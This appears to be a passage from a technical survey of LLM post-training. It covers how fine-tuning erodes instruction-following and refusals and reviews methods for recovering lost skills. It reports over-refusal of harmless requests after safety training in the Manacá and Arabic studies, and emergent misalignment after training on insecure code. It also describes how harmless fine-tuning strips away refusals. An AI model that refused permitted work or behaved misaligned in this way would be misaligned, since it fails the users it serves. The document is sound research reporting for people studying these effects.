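| IFEval | 88.6 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 89.4 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | 73.1 | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| Turkish MMLU | 82.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |

After SFT, the model mostly stopped switching to English, but it scored lower on every test. Its largest drop, 15.7 points on IFEval, was more than twice the next largest.

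Reinforcement learning restored much of the model's maths ability but only two points on IFEval, which is about the test's standard error. The IFEval score stayed between 74.0 and 75.7 from step 50 to step 300, so longer training didn't help. The reward gave no credit for following a user's instructions, so there was little reason to expect that skill to return. In Gnani-Evon, English IFEval rose by 16 points under a reward that also left out general instruction-following, but the Turkish result shows that developers can't rely on such a gain.

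It is less clear why SFT did so much damage. The average response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 1,752 words to 330, and a model that reasons less may check fewer of the constraints. Bingöl and Türkoğlu think the model partly copied the length of its training examples, which came from a model with a limit on its output. They also trained for five passes through the data at a fairly high learning rate, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

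The training method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. LoRA often causes less forgetting than training all the weights, but it didn't prevent the loss here.

### Continued pretraining on ordinary text

For many languages, developers have plenty of ordinary text but few examples of instructions and responses. They can continue pretraining the assistant on that text, but this trains it to predict documents again. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, found that such training could damage an assistant's earlier abilities, and singled out repetitive output as a problem.

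Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, measured the damage in OLMo 2 assistants with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. The table shows scores on English tests, averaged over the five languages.

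| English test | 7B, before → after | 13B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.5 → 45.6 | 76.3 → 44.8 |
| GSM8K | 79.6 → 60.8 | 85.3 → 74.0 |
| Safety | 85.1 → 79.7 | 82.1 → 73.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 88.0 → 84.2 | 89.7 → 89.2 |

The larger model lost 31.5 points on IFEval but only half a point on reading comprehension. Its reading comprehension in the new languages rose from 37.4 to 49.2, so a developer who tested only reading comprehension would have seen a large gain and almost no loss.

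Part of the problem may be that ordinary text has no markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that training on such text can corrupt abilities that depend on this format. Some models also began to mix languages. Even when the researchers froze about half the weights, chosen at random, 6.4 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter models' answers to English requests mixed languages or were in the new language. One model, asked in English how to look after a wooden table, switched between English and Igbo within a sentence.

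Using less text reduced the damage. After training on only 20 million tokens of Igbo, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 on IFEval, 3 points below its starting score. Its AlpacaEval score still fell from 32.6 to 17.1, so IFEval alone would have greatly understated the damage.

The effects of further training depend on whether it comes before or after instruction-tuning. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting when developers continued pretraining base models on code or maths. Those models had no assistant behaviour to lose yet, and developers could still instruction-tune them afterwards.

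### When the model keeps the knowledge but not the skill

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested the same facts in two forms to separate lost knowledge from weaker instruction-following. They tested knowledge alone by checking whether the model ranked "Tokyo" above the other options as a continuation of a phrase about Japan's capital, and instruction-following by asking it to choose the number of the right answer from a list.

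Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in sequence, including summarizing meetings, completing code and answering science questions. On general tests outside the training tasks, accuracy fell by 10.24 points when the tests were in instruction form but rose by 1.93 points when they were in knowledge form. Most of the apparent forgetting therefore came from weaker instruction-following.

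This experiment tested instruction-following only in a narrow sense. The researchers compared the probabilities of a few possible answers, so they measured whether the model selects an option in the requested form, not whether it can write a response that satisfies a word limit. The model was also small and is now old. But the size and direction of the gap agree with results from continued pretraining, after which scores fell much more on IFEval than on reading comprehension.

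Jiang and colleagues then looked for the missing skill inside the model. They gave it worked examples of a task and recorded the average activity of ten attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. They summed these averages to get an "instruction vector", a list of numbers that represents the task. Putting the vector back into the fine-tuned model could restore its performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

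By contrast, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 14.67 points compared with no examples, although similar prompts had helped the code models that Harmon and colleagues tested.

Such losses may not last through every later task. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also fine-tuned four chat models, of 7 to 13 billion parameters, on tasks in sequence. The models' performance often fell at first and then recovered as training moved on to other tasks.

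### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's refusals even when nobody intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the best-known early demonstration, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and responses. The effect was smaller than with harmful training data.

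Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They used versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, and repeated each training run five times with a different random seed each time, which changes details such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

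The models complied with more of the unsafe requests after fine-tuning in every case, but the size of the increase varied a good deal. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73 per cent of the requests in one run and 82 per cent in another, and the two runs differed only by chance. A single run can therefore make one dataset look safer than another when there is no real difference.

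This experiment may not represent a finished assistant well. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they give the names and links of the base versions. If they used the base versions, fine-tuning had fewer refusals to remove.

More recent results show a similar pattern in models that did start as assistants:

- *SafeTune* (2026) reports on a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. Its score on a medical exam hardly changed (52.5 before, 50.6 after).
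- *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Explicitly harmful data did more damage.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Safety was worse in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models but consistently better in UltraMedical.

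The UltraMedical result shows that specialist training doesn't always weaken refusals. The figures above come from small models, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in the strongest assistants of 2026.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that safety losses after training on harmless data are a structural property of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues have evidence that the data matters more than the procedure. When they replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with the Llama model's own, the same training procedure did far less harm. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer, though a small loss appeared later.

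### How a few early tokens can decide a refusal

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A reply that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one.

Suppose a model opens 95 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with words of refusal. It always refuses after such an opening and refuses 10 per cent of the time after any other, so its overall refusal rate is 95.5 per cent. If fine-tuning on ordinary answers lowers the share of refusal openings to 60 per cent but doesn't change how the model continues after each opening, the overall rate falls to 64 per cent.

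There is good evidence that the early tokens of a response matter to safety. When Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for those tokens, its safety behaviour lasted longer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that, after safety training, a model differs little from its base model at later token positions.

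This explanation works better for refusals than for instruction-following. A model can break a word limit or leave out a required keyword at any point in a response, so a change in the first few tokens probably can't account for most of the IFEval losses. The explanation also leaves open why harmless examples would change those tokens.

### A pull back towards the base model

A broader explanation is that assistants tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency "elasticity". They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data. Under their assumptions, a small amount of new training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset according to

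|D| × ΔKL ≈ the same constant for every dataset

where |D| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and post-training used 10 billion, the fit to the post-training data would change 1,000 times as much. The researchers compare this to stretching a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where the soft spring does most of the stretching.

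The comparison greatly simplifies training. The theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, but real training goes through them in sequence, and the latest data has far more influence than its size would suggest. Without that added influence, a few thousand examples could hardly turn a base model into an assistant.

Ji and colleagues also tested the idea directly by saving three checkpoints during SFT and training each on text from another. Moving back towards the base model gave a lower training loss than moving forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. However, some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, and one set may have been easier to predict.

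In another experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews changed fastest at first and ended up more negative than the others. Larger models and models with more pretraining also changed faster at first, although none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters. The effect of extra pretraining could equally come from the more fragile weights that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining.

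Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a more detailed account that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. In its simplest form, it covers the choice of one token and assumes that safe and unsafe replies never use the same one. The change in the share of safe replies during a small step of SFT is then proportional to

S(1 − S) × [Σ(aᵢ − uᵢ)pᵢ − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σuᵢ²]

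where S is the current share of safe replies, aᵢ and uᵢ are the probabilities of token i within safe and unsafe replies, and pᵢ is its probability in the training data. The first sum is the push from the new data. The other terms depend only on the model and describe its tendency to rebound.

Suppose 90 per cent of the replies are safe, the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten opening tokens, and the new data is harmless and uses none of the tokens that begin either kind of reply. If every safe reply starts with the same token, the bracket equals −0.89. If the safe replies are also spread evenly over ten opening tokens, it equals −0.08. A model that always refuses with the same stock phrase would therefore lose its refusals about eleven times as fast as one that varies how its refusals begin in this way.

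The formula also fits the result with self-written answers. If the training data has the same probabilities as the model's current replies, the first sum cancels the others, so the share of safe replies doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safety examples that ranged from a fixed template to many different styles. They then trained the models on ordinary Alpaca examples. When models were equally safe, those trained on less varied safety data lost their safety faster. This agrees with the theory, but they could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size. They also started from base models with a short round of instruction-tuning, so a finished assistant might behave differently.

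A simple return to the base model can't explain all of the researchers' results. In further experiments, they trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the scores were back near the starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first round relearned the behaviour faster, even though the scores before relearning were about the same, so some trace of the earlier training must have survived the reversal.

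### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. Fraser and colleagues recount that the model then behaved badly on a range of requests that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called "emergent misalignment".

This case differs from the loss of refusals after training on Alpaca or Dolly because the code examples did contain something harmful. The damage could still happen by accident, since a developer could collect flawed code without knowing it. A coding test might not reveal the change in the model's other answers.

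Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller models with a later dataset of bad responses, and tested the models on 44 prompts designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. A few steps of SFT on good responses removed most of the bad behaviour, but the recovered models could relapse quickly after further bad training. A good score after this SFT therefore doesn't show that a model is as stable as one that never had the problem.

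### Adding refusals to an existing assistant

More training is also an unreliable way to fix a safety problem found late. DPO lowered the safety scores of Tülu 3 and the non-reasoning Olmo 3, and it can fail to add refusals that a model lacks.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese assistant refuse harmful requests. Two were on an earlier generation of the model, and the third was on the newer one. The third attempt and one of the earlier two used existing preference pairs.

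The remaining attempt used pairs that contrasted a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average margin slightly above 1. In a separate test, however, it refused none of the 16 harmful requests.

The DPO formula shows how this can happen. The average reward for the preferred refusals was 0.85, and β was 0.1, so training had made a typical refusal e^8.5, or about 4,900, times more likely. If the model would originally have written that exact refusal one time in a billion, it would now write it about one time in 200,000. Menezes and colleagues also point out that the training measure compares two complete responses, while whether the model refuses depends largely on its first token.

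SFT on the newer model was more successful. The final dataset combined 1,539 refusals with 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples. The model had refused about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests before this training, and afterwards it refused 97.2 per cent of 218 such requests.

The training also led the model to refuse 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless requests. An earlier training mixture, in which only 10.6 per cent of the examples were general, had led it to refuse half the harmless requests in a smaller test. Its score on a Portuguese version of IFEval fell from 27.8 to 22.2, but this is weak evidence of a loss in instruction-following because the test appears, judging by the scores, to have had only 36 prompts.

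Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, studied the same trade-off in five assistants that can use Arabic. SFT on refusals alone soon taught all of them to refuse almost everything, so the researchers mixed in helpful answers. They then applied DPO with pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order. It leaves out one model whose DPO result isn't directly comparable.

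| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 |

DPO made three of the models refuse less and Llama refuse more. The Qwen models refused fewer harmful requests but became more helpful on harmless ones, while ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by about four points with almost no gain in helpfulness on harmless ones. These figures count only refusals. Human reviewers checked 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful requests and judged 25 of them harmful. The rest included confused answers and partial refusals.

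The gains from SFT carried over only partly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. The harmful training examples and most of the test prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic. On a separate set of Arabizi prompts, SFT raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmful requests from 30.0 to 43.3 per cent. The automatic judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, agreeing with human labels 77.5 per cent of the time.

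DPO could also give very different results for the same model. With another set of preference pairs, Llama refused 29.5 per cent of harmless requests after one run and 74.8 per cent after another. The data files for the two runs had the examples in a different order, but the software may have reshuffled them, so Zbib and colleagues could not tell whether the order caused the difference.

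## Methods for keeping earlier skills through later stages

Developers can keep training an old skill while teaching a new one, or let the old skill weaken and restore it afterwards. Restoring it may take little training, since much of what looks like forgetting is a failure to use abilities the model still has.

### Mixing earlier data into later stages

The most direct method adds examples from an earlier stage to the data for the new one. The loss becomes

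L = L_new + λ L_old

where λ sets the weight of the old examples. OpenAI did this in InstructGPT when it added pretraining text to RLHF. With SFT, the main cost is the computation spent on the old examples. Repeating reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to make new attempts at the old tasks, and the developer must keep the simulated environments and scoring programs for them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, a study of agents that learn several skills in sequence, consider this impractical for agent training.

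Training on several skills together can work better than training on them one at a time. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from one SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. In one run they applied reinforcement learning to instruction-following, then maths, then software engineering, and in another they mixed all three. They scored each result on a scale where 0 is the SFT checkpoint and 1 is a specialist trained only in that domain. In maths, the mixed run scored 0.89 and the sequential run scored 0.57, partly because the sequential run's maths scores fell during the software engineering stage.

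The sequential run trained instruction-following first, but the final model kept the skill. It scored 95.8 on IFEval, about the same as the specialist's 95.5 and slightly above the mixed run's 94.6. Mixing protected maths, but it was not needed to preserve instruction-following.

### Training on SFT and preference data together

Preference training usually has no term for the SFT examples, so the model can get worse at them without any rise in the loss. Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, train on a weighted sum of the two losses instead:

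λ L_DPO + (1 − λ) L_SFT

One version of their method picks one of the two losses at random for each update, with fixed probabilities. Another estimates which loss is further from the best value it could reach alone, and updates on that one. They prove that, under their assumptions, training on the losses in sequence gives a worse trade-off between them than training on both jointly. In their experiments, joint training also did better with a similar amount of compute.

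A better trade-off between losses doesn't guarantee a better assistant. InstructGPT's developers found that loss was an imperfect guide to quality when they chose their SFT checkpoint. Joint training also changes which reference model DPO can use. The usual choice is the finished SFT model, but it doesn't exist yet when SFT and DPO run together, so the developer has to use an earlier model.

### Averaging weights from before and after a stage

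A developer can also blend the weights saved before a stage with those that came out of it:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Blending the old and new weights needs no further training, only tests of a few values of the mixing weight α. To see why it can work, suppose each task's loss is lowest at its own weights and rises as the square of the distance from them. If a full move to the new weights raises the old task's loss by 1 and lowers the new task's loss by 1, a move halfway raises the old task's loss by only 0.25 and lowers the new task's loss by 0.75. Real losses may not have this shape, especially when a stage has moved the weights a long way.

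Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* on models including the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. Of the methods they compared, averaging gave the best trade-off between reward and retained abilities. The trade-off varied between layers of the network, so they also developed a version that sets α separately for different layers. However, Harmon and colleagues found that averaging did not reliably reduce forgetting across models in general.

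### Alternating SFT and reinforcement learning in Limite 1B

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used averaging to move back and forth between SFT and reinforcement learning. Limite is a 1-billion-parameter maths model. The team trained it on a larger model's solutions and with DPO, then did two runs of reinforcement learning at unusually high learning rates. Both runs eventually collapsed, so the team kept earlier checkpoints from before that point.

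They then ran a short round of SFT on topics where the model was weak, to add solutions it rarely produced. To preserve the behaviour the model had learned from its own attempts, they averaged the resulting weights with those from before the round. After a second round of SFT and averaging, they began a third run of reinforcement learning. The SFT data also included some of the model's own solutions, to limit drift.

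The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems, with two limits on response length. The team estimated the SFT figures at the shorter limit by cutting off longer responses.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2026, 61,000 tokens | AIME 2026, 127,000 tokens | BeyondAIME, 61,000 tokens | BeyondAIME, 127,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 81.7 | 81.8 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| After DPO | 83.5 | 91.3 | 52.3 | 66.0 |
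| After first RL run | 87.5 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| After second RL run | 87.4 | 87.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| After SFT and averaging | about 90.4 | 91.4 | about 67.8 | 72.4 |

With the longer limit, SFT and averaging raised the BeyondAIME score by 7 points, and the third run of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.3. But Prignano and colleagues did not test the same SFT without averaging. Some of the SFT solutions also came from much larger models, which could explain the gain.

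A separate test, at an earlier point in the pipeline, averaged three parallel runs from the base model. On a set of maths problems, the individual runs scored 71.6 to 74.6 when reasoning before answering, while the averaged model scored 80.2. This is good evidence for averaging similar runs, but it doesn't show that averaging across SFT and reinforcement learning preserves skills.

The table also shows how much a stage's apparent effect can depend on the test settings. At the shorter limit, DPO seemed to lower the BeyondAIME score by 5 points, and the first reinforcement learning run seemed to raise it by 13. At the longer limit, DPO raised the score by almost 7 points and reinforcement learning left it unchanged. On this test, reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to finish sooner. At the longer limit, the average response had grown to about 49,500 tokens after DPO and fell to 30,500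 after reinforcement learning.

Limite's developers gave it very little instruction-tuning, so it is not evidence about how to keep instruction-following through later training. When asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it began describing cells that divide in two.

### Letting the original model write the final answer

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes a method that leaves the fine-tuned model as it is and also keeps the original assistant in use. It answers each request in three steps:

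1. The fine-tuned model writes an answer.
2. A program puts the request, that answer and a fixed set of instructions into a prompt for the original assistant.
3. The original assistant writes the final response, changing the first answer only where it finds an error or an unmet requirement.

The table shows average scores for eight pairs of models in maths and eight in coding.

| Test | Original assistant | Fine-tuned model | Both together |
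|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, maths models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |

The pair can also succeed on tasks that both models fail alone. In one example, the task was to find a remainder and answer without capital letters. The original assistant used no capitals but made an arithmetic mistake, while the fine-tuned model got the right answer but wrote a capital R. Together they produced the right answer in lower case. On MathIF, the pair gave a correct answer that met every instruction 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.2 per cent for always choosing the better of the two models' separate answers.

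The method requires the developer to run two models. For maths and coding, the second response added at most 13 per cent to the number of tokens generated, because the first model's reasoning was already very long. For estimates of the nutrients in a meal, where first answers were short, the second response was about twice as long as the first.

A weak original assistant can undo the benefit. A 7-billion-parameter assistant often returned only the final answer in a box and ignored the formatting instructions. Pairs with this assistant scored an average of 7.5 points lower than the assistant alone on following instructions in MathIF, while pairs with a 32-billion-parameter assistant scored 1.8 points lower than that assistant alone. Repeating the request at the end of the prompt raised the average score for following instructions from 36.1 to 45.8.

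The method also did little to restore refusals. The researchers paired each of seven assistants with a version altered to remove its refusals. Attacks succeeded 17.4 per cent of the time against the original assistants, 71.1 per cent against the altered versions and 62.3 per cent against the pairs. The researchers prompted the original assistant to correct errors but did not mention safety, so different instructions might work better.

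### On-policy distillation with one teacher

On-policy distillation trains a student model on responses it generates itself. A stronger teacher model assigns a probability to every token in each response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but for each token instead of once per answer.

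Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, both applied to the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint, already trained on larger models' responses, scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800.

That comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation takes little compute only for a developer who already has a better model. Distillation also raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0 to 93.3, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0. This fits the idea that a teacher can show a student solutions the student rarely finds, although the difference is only one problem out of 30.

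### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Ma and colleagues use several teachers to combine skills that would interfere with each other in a single run. They call the method MOPD, and it has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain, which gives one SFT checkpoint.
2. Copy that checkpoint once for each domain, and train each copy with reinforcement learning in its own domain.
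3. Freeze these specialists as teachers, and start a student from the original SFT checkpoint.
4. Have the student respond to prompts from all the domains, and train it on each response with the teacher for that domain.

The loss is

L = E[(1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))]

where y is a response the student wrote, |y| is its length, t runs over its positions and v over every possible token. At each position, p(v) is the student's probability for the token and q(v) is the matching teacher's. The inner sum is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Researchers call it the "reverse" KL because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. A token that the student favours and the teacher considers unlikely adds a lot to the loss, while a token that the student almost never uses adds very little.

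The main version of MOPD estimates the gradient from the tokens the student actually wrote. It gives each one an advantage of

log q − log p

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 instead, the advantage is about −1.4. Unlike GRPO, MOPD gives each token its own advantage and needs only one answer per prompt.

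This loss is closely related to the formula for preference training when a specialist has reached the best solution for its reward with a KL penalty towards the SFT checkpoint. Ignoring the division by length, moving the student towards that specialist is then the same as raising the reward while staying close to the checkpoint, but training the student does not require the specialist's reward program. Real specialists do not reach this ideal, so they also pass on their own mistakes.

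### Why a shared starting point helps

A teacher's probabilities are most useful on text that the teacher might have generated. If the teacher assigns low probability to most of the student's tokens, training mainly pushes the student away from its current outputs, and the teacher's predictions for the rest of such an unfamiliar response may be poor. Specialist teachers and a student from the same SFT checkpoint start out similar because they differ only by the specialists' reinforcement learning.

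Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the maths specialist with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. At the start of training, the student diverged from this teacher by about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from the original specialist. The student then scored 51.6 on AIME 2026, below the SFT checkpoint's 54.5, while the student trained with the original specialist scored 65.3. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1 per cent. Scores in software engineering, where the teacher had not changed, hardly moved.

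How well a model learns from a teacher seems to depend on how similarly the two behave. Starting from the same checkpoint is a convenient way to make them similar, but it is neither necessary nor always sufficient. The small Qwen3 model learned well from a larger one, but it had already imitated larger models' responses, which probably brought it closer to its teacher. Wang and colleagues tried to restore a model's search skills by using its own earlier checkpoint as the teacher. With reverse KL alone, training collapsed until every response ran past the length limit. SFT on another task between the two checkpoints may have moved them too far apart.

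To stop the collapse, Wang and colleagues added a second loss term, forward KL, at positions where the teacher was uncertain. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it penalizes the student for dropping options to which the teacher still assigns substantial probability. Training with both terms remained stable. Training with forward KL alone was also stable, but the student learned less.

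### How MOPD compares with the alternatives

The table compares ways of combining maths, instruction-following and software skills, all starting from the same SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column averages scores on the 0-to-1 scale across the three domains, and also uses AIME 2025.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
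| SFT checkpoint | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.94 |
| RL on all domains mixed | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| RL on one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
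| Averaging the specialists' weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 0.33 |

MOPD has the best overall score and no weak domain, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning in the last column is less certain than it looks. More than 60 per cent of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where MOPD solved 8 more of the 500 tasks and each model attempted each task once. MOPD also has a lower IFEval score than most of the alternatives.

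Plain averaging did poorly because averaging three specialists keeps only a third of each one's weight change from the SFT checkpoint. If skills grew in proportion to the change and did not affect each other, the average would keep a third of the gain, which is almost exactly what happened. Adding the changes at a larger scale, a method called task arithmetic, works much better but requires the developer to find suitable scales.

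MOPD's performance levelled off after about 25,000 training responses in instruction-following and 30,000 in software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 responses, so MOPD did not use fewer responses overall. Its practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

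Developers can also repeat the process. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the finished student and distilled them back into it. This raised the overall score from 0.94 to 0.99 and IFEval from 93.8 to 95.4.

Xiaomi also used MOPD to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The student matched or beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests. Its largest shortfall was on IFBench, an instruction-following test, where it scored 66.7 against the specialist's 68.9, but it had scored only 55.4 before distillation.

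### Adoption in Solar Open 2 and other models

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter Korean model whose post-training ends with MOPD. Upstage first ran SFT and a general round of reinforcement learning, then trained twelve specialists, each with further SFT and reinforcement learning of its own. Between them, the specialists cover maths, coding, search, instruction-following, safety and human preferences. The last stage therefore teaches instruction-following again, so the model doesn't have to retain it intact through every stage after the first SFT.

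Upstage calculates the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which avoids the noise of judging only the token the student sampled. It gives the student no separate reward for correct answers, so the student has no reward program to exploit. Each prompt also needs only one response, so each update can cover more prompts. Without the reward, the student is less likely to surpass its teachers, but Upstage accepts this because its goal is to match them.

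Wang and colleagues report that other developers have adapted the method. DeepSeek-V4 combines specialist models mainly through multi-teacher distillation. GLM-5 has a final distillation stage to recover skills that earlier stages weakened. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is trained with reinforcement learning in sequential stages, and the best checkpoint for each test category serves as a teacher, so the final model can recover skills that peaked midway through training.

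### Learning from filtered samples of specialists

A simpler way to combine specialists is to have each one generate many responses, discard the bad ones and use the rest for SFT. Microsoft did this with MAI-Thinking-1, then added a light round of reinforcement learning for safety, style and fewer unnecessary refusals. It kept some science and coding problems in that round to protect the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT, which restarted from the base model, also used filtered responses from an earlier model.

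Filtered samples are easier to use than a live teacher because the developer can check them in advance, reuse them and train on them with ordinary SFT software. The specialists also don't need to resemble the student as closely. But, as with any SFT on another model's responses, the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, this weakness appeared mainly in software engineering, where one task can take dozens of steps. SFT on the specialists' responses achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain there, while MOPD achieved 95 per cent. In instruction-following, SFT slightly outperformed the specialist overall. Imitation may be enough when a response is short and the developer can check it fully.

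### Agents that learn several skills in sequence

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in four stages: maths, search, customer service for an online shop, and instruction-following. All four stages used reinforcement learning, but the search and customer-service stages began with SFT to teach the model the format for calling tools. The team then tried several ways to recover lost skills. The first three methods below use either the final checkpoint or an average of the checkpoints from all four stages.

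| Model | AIME 2026 | Search (Natural Questions) | Customer service (τ³-Retail) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction-following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Recovery by multi-teacher distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
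| Recovery by SFT on specialists' samples | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Recovery by averaging weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate add-on weights for each skill | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

The customer-service stage removed almost all of the earlier gains in maths and search. Training on instruction-following then raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5, although that stage included no search tasks. The model had probably kept much of its search ability through the customer-service stage but stopped using it properly.

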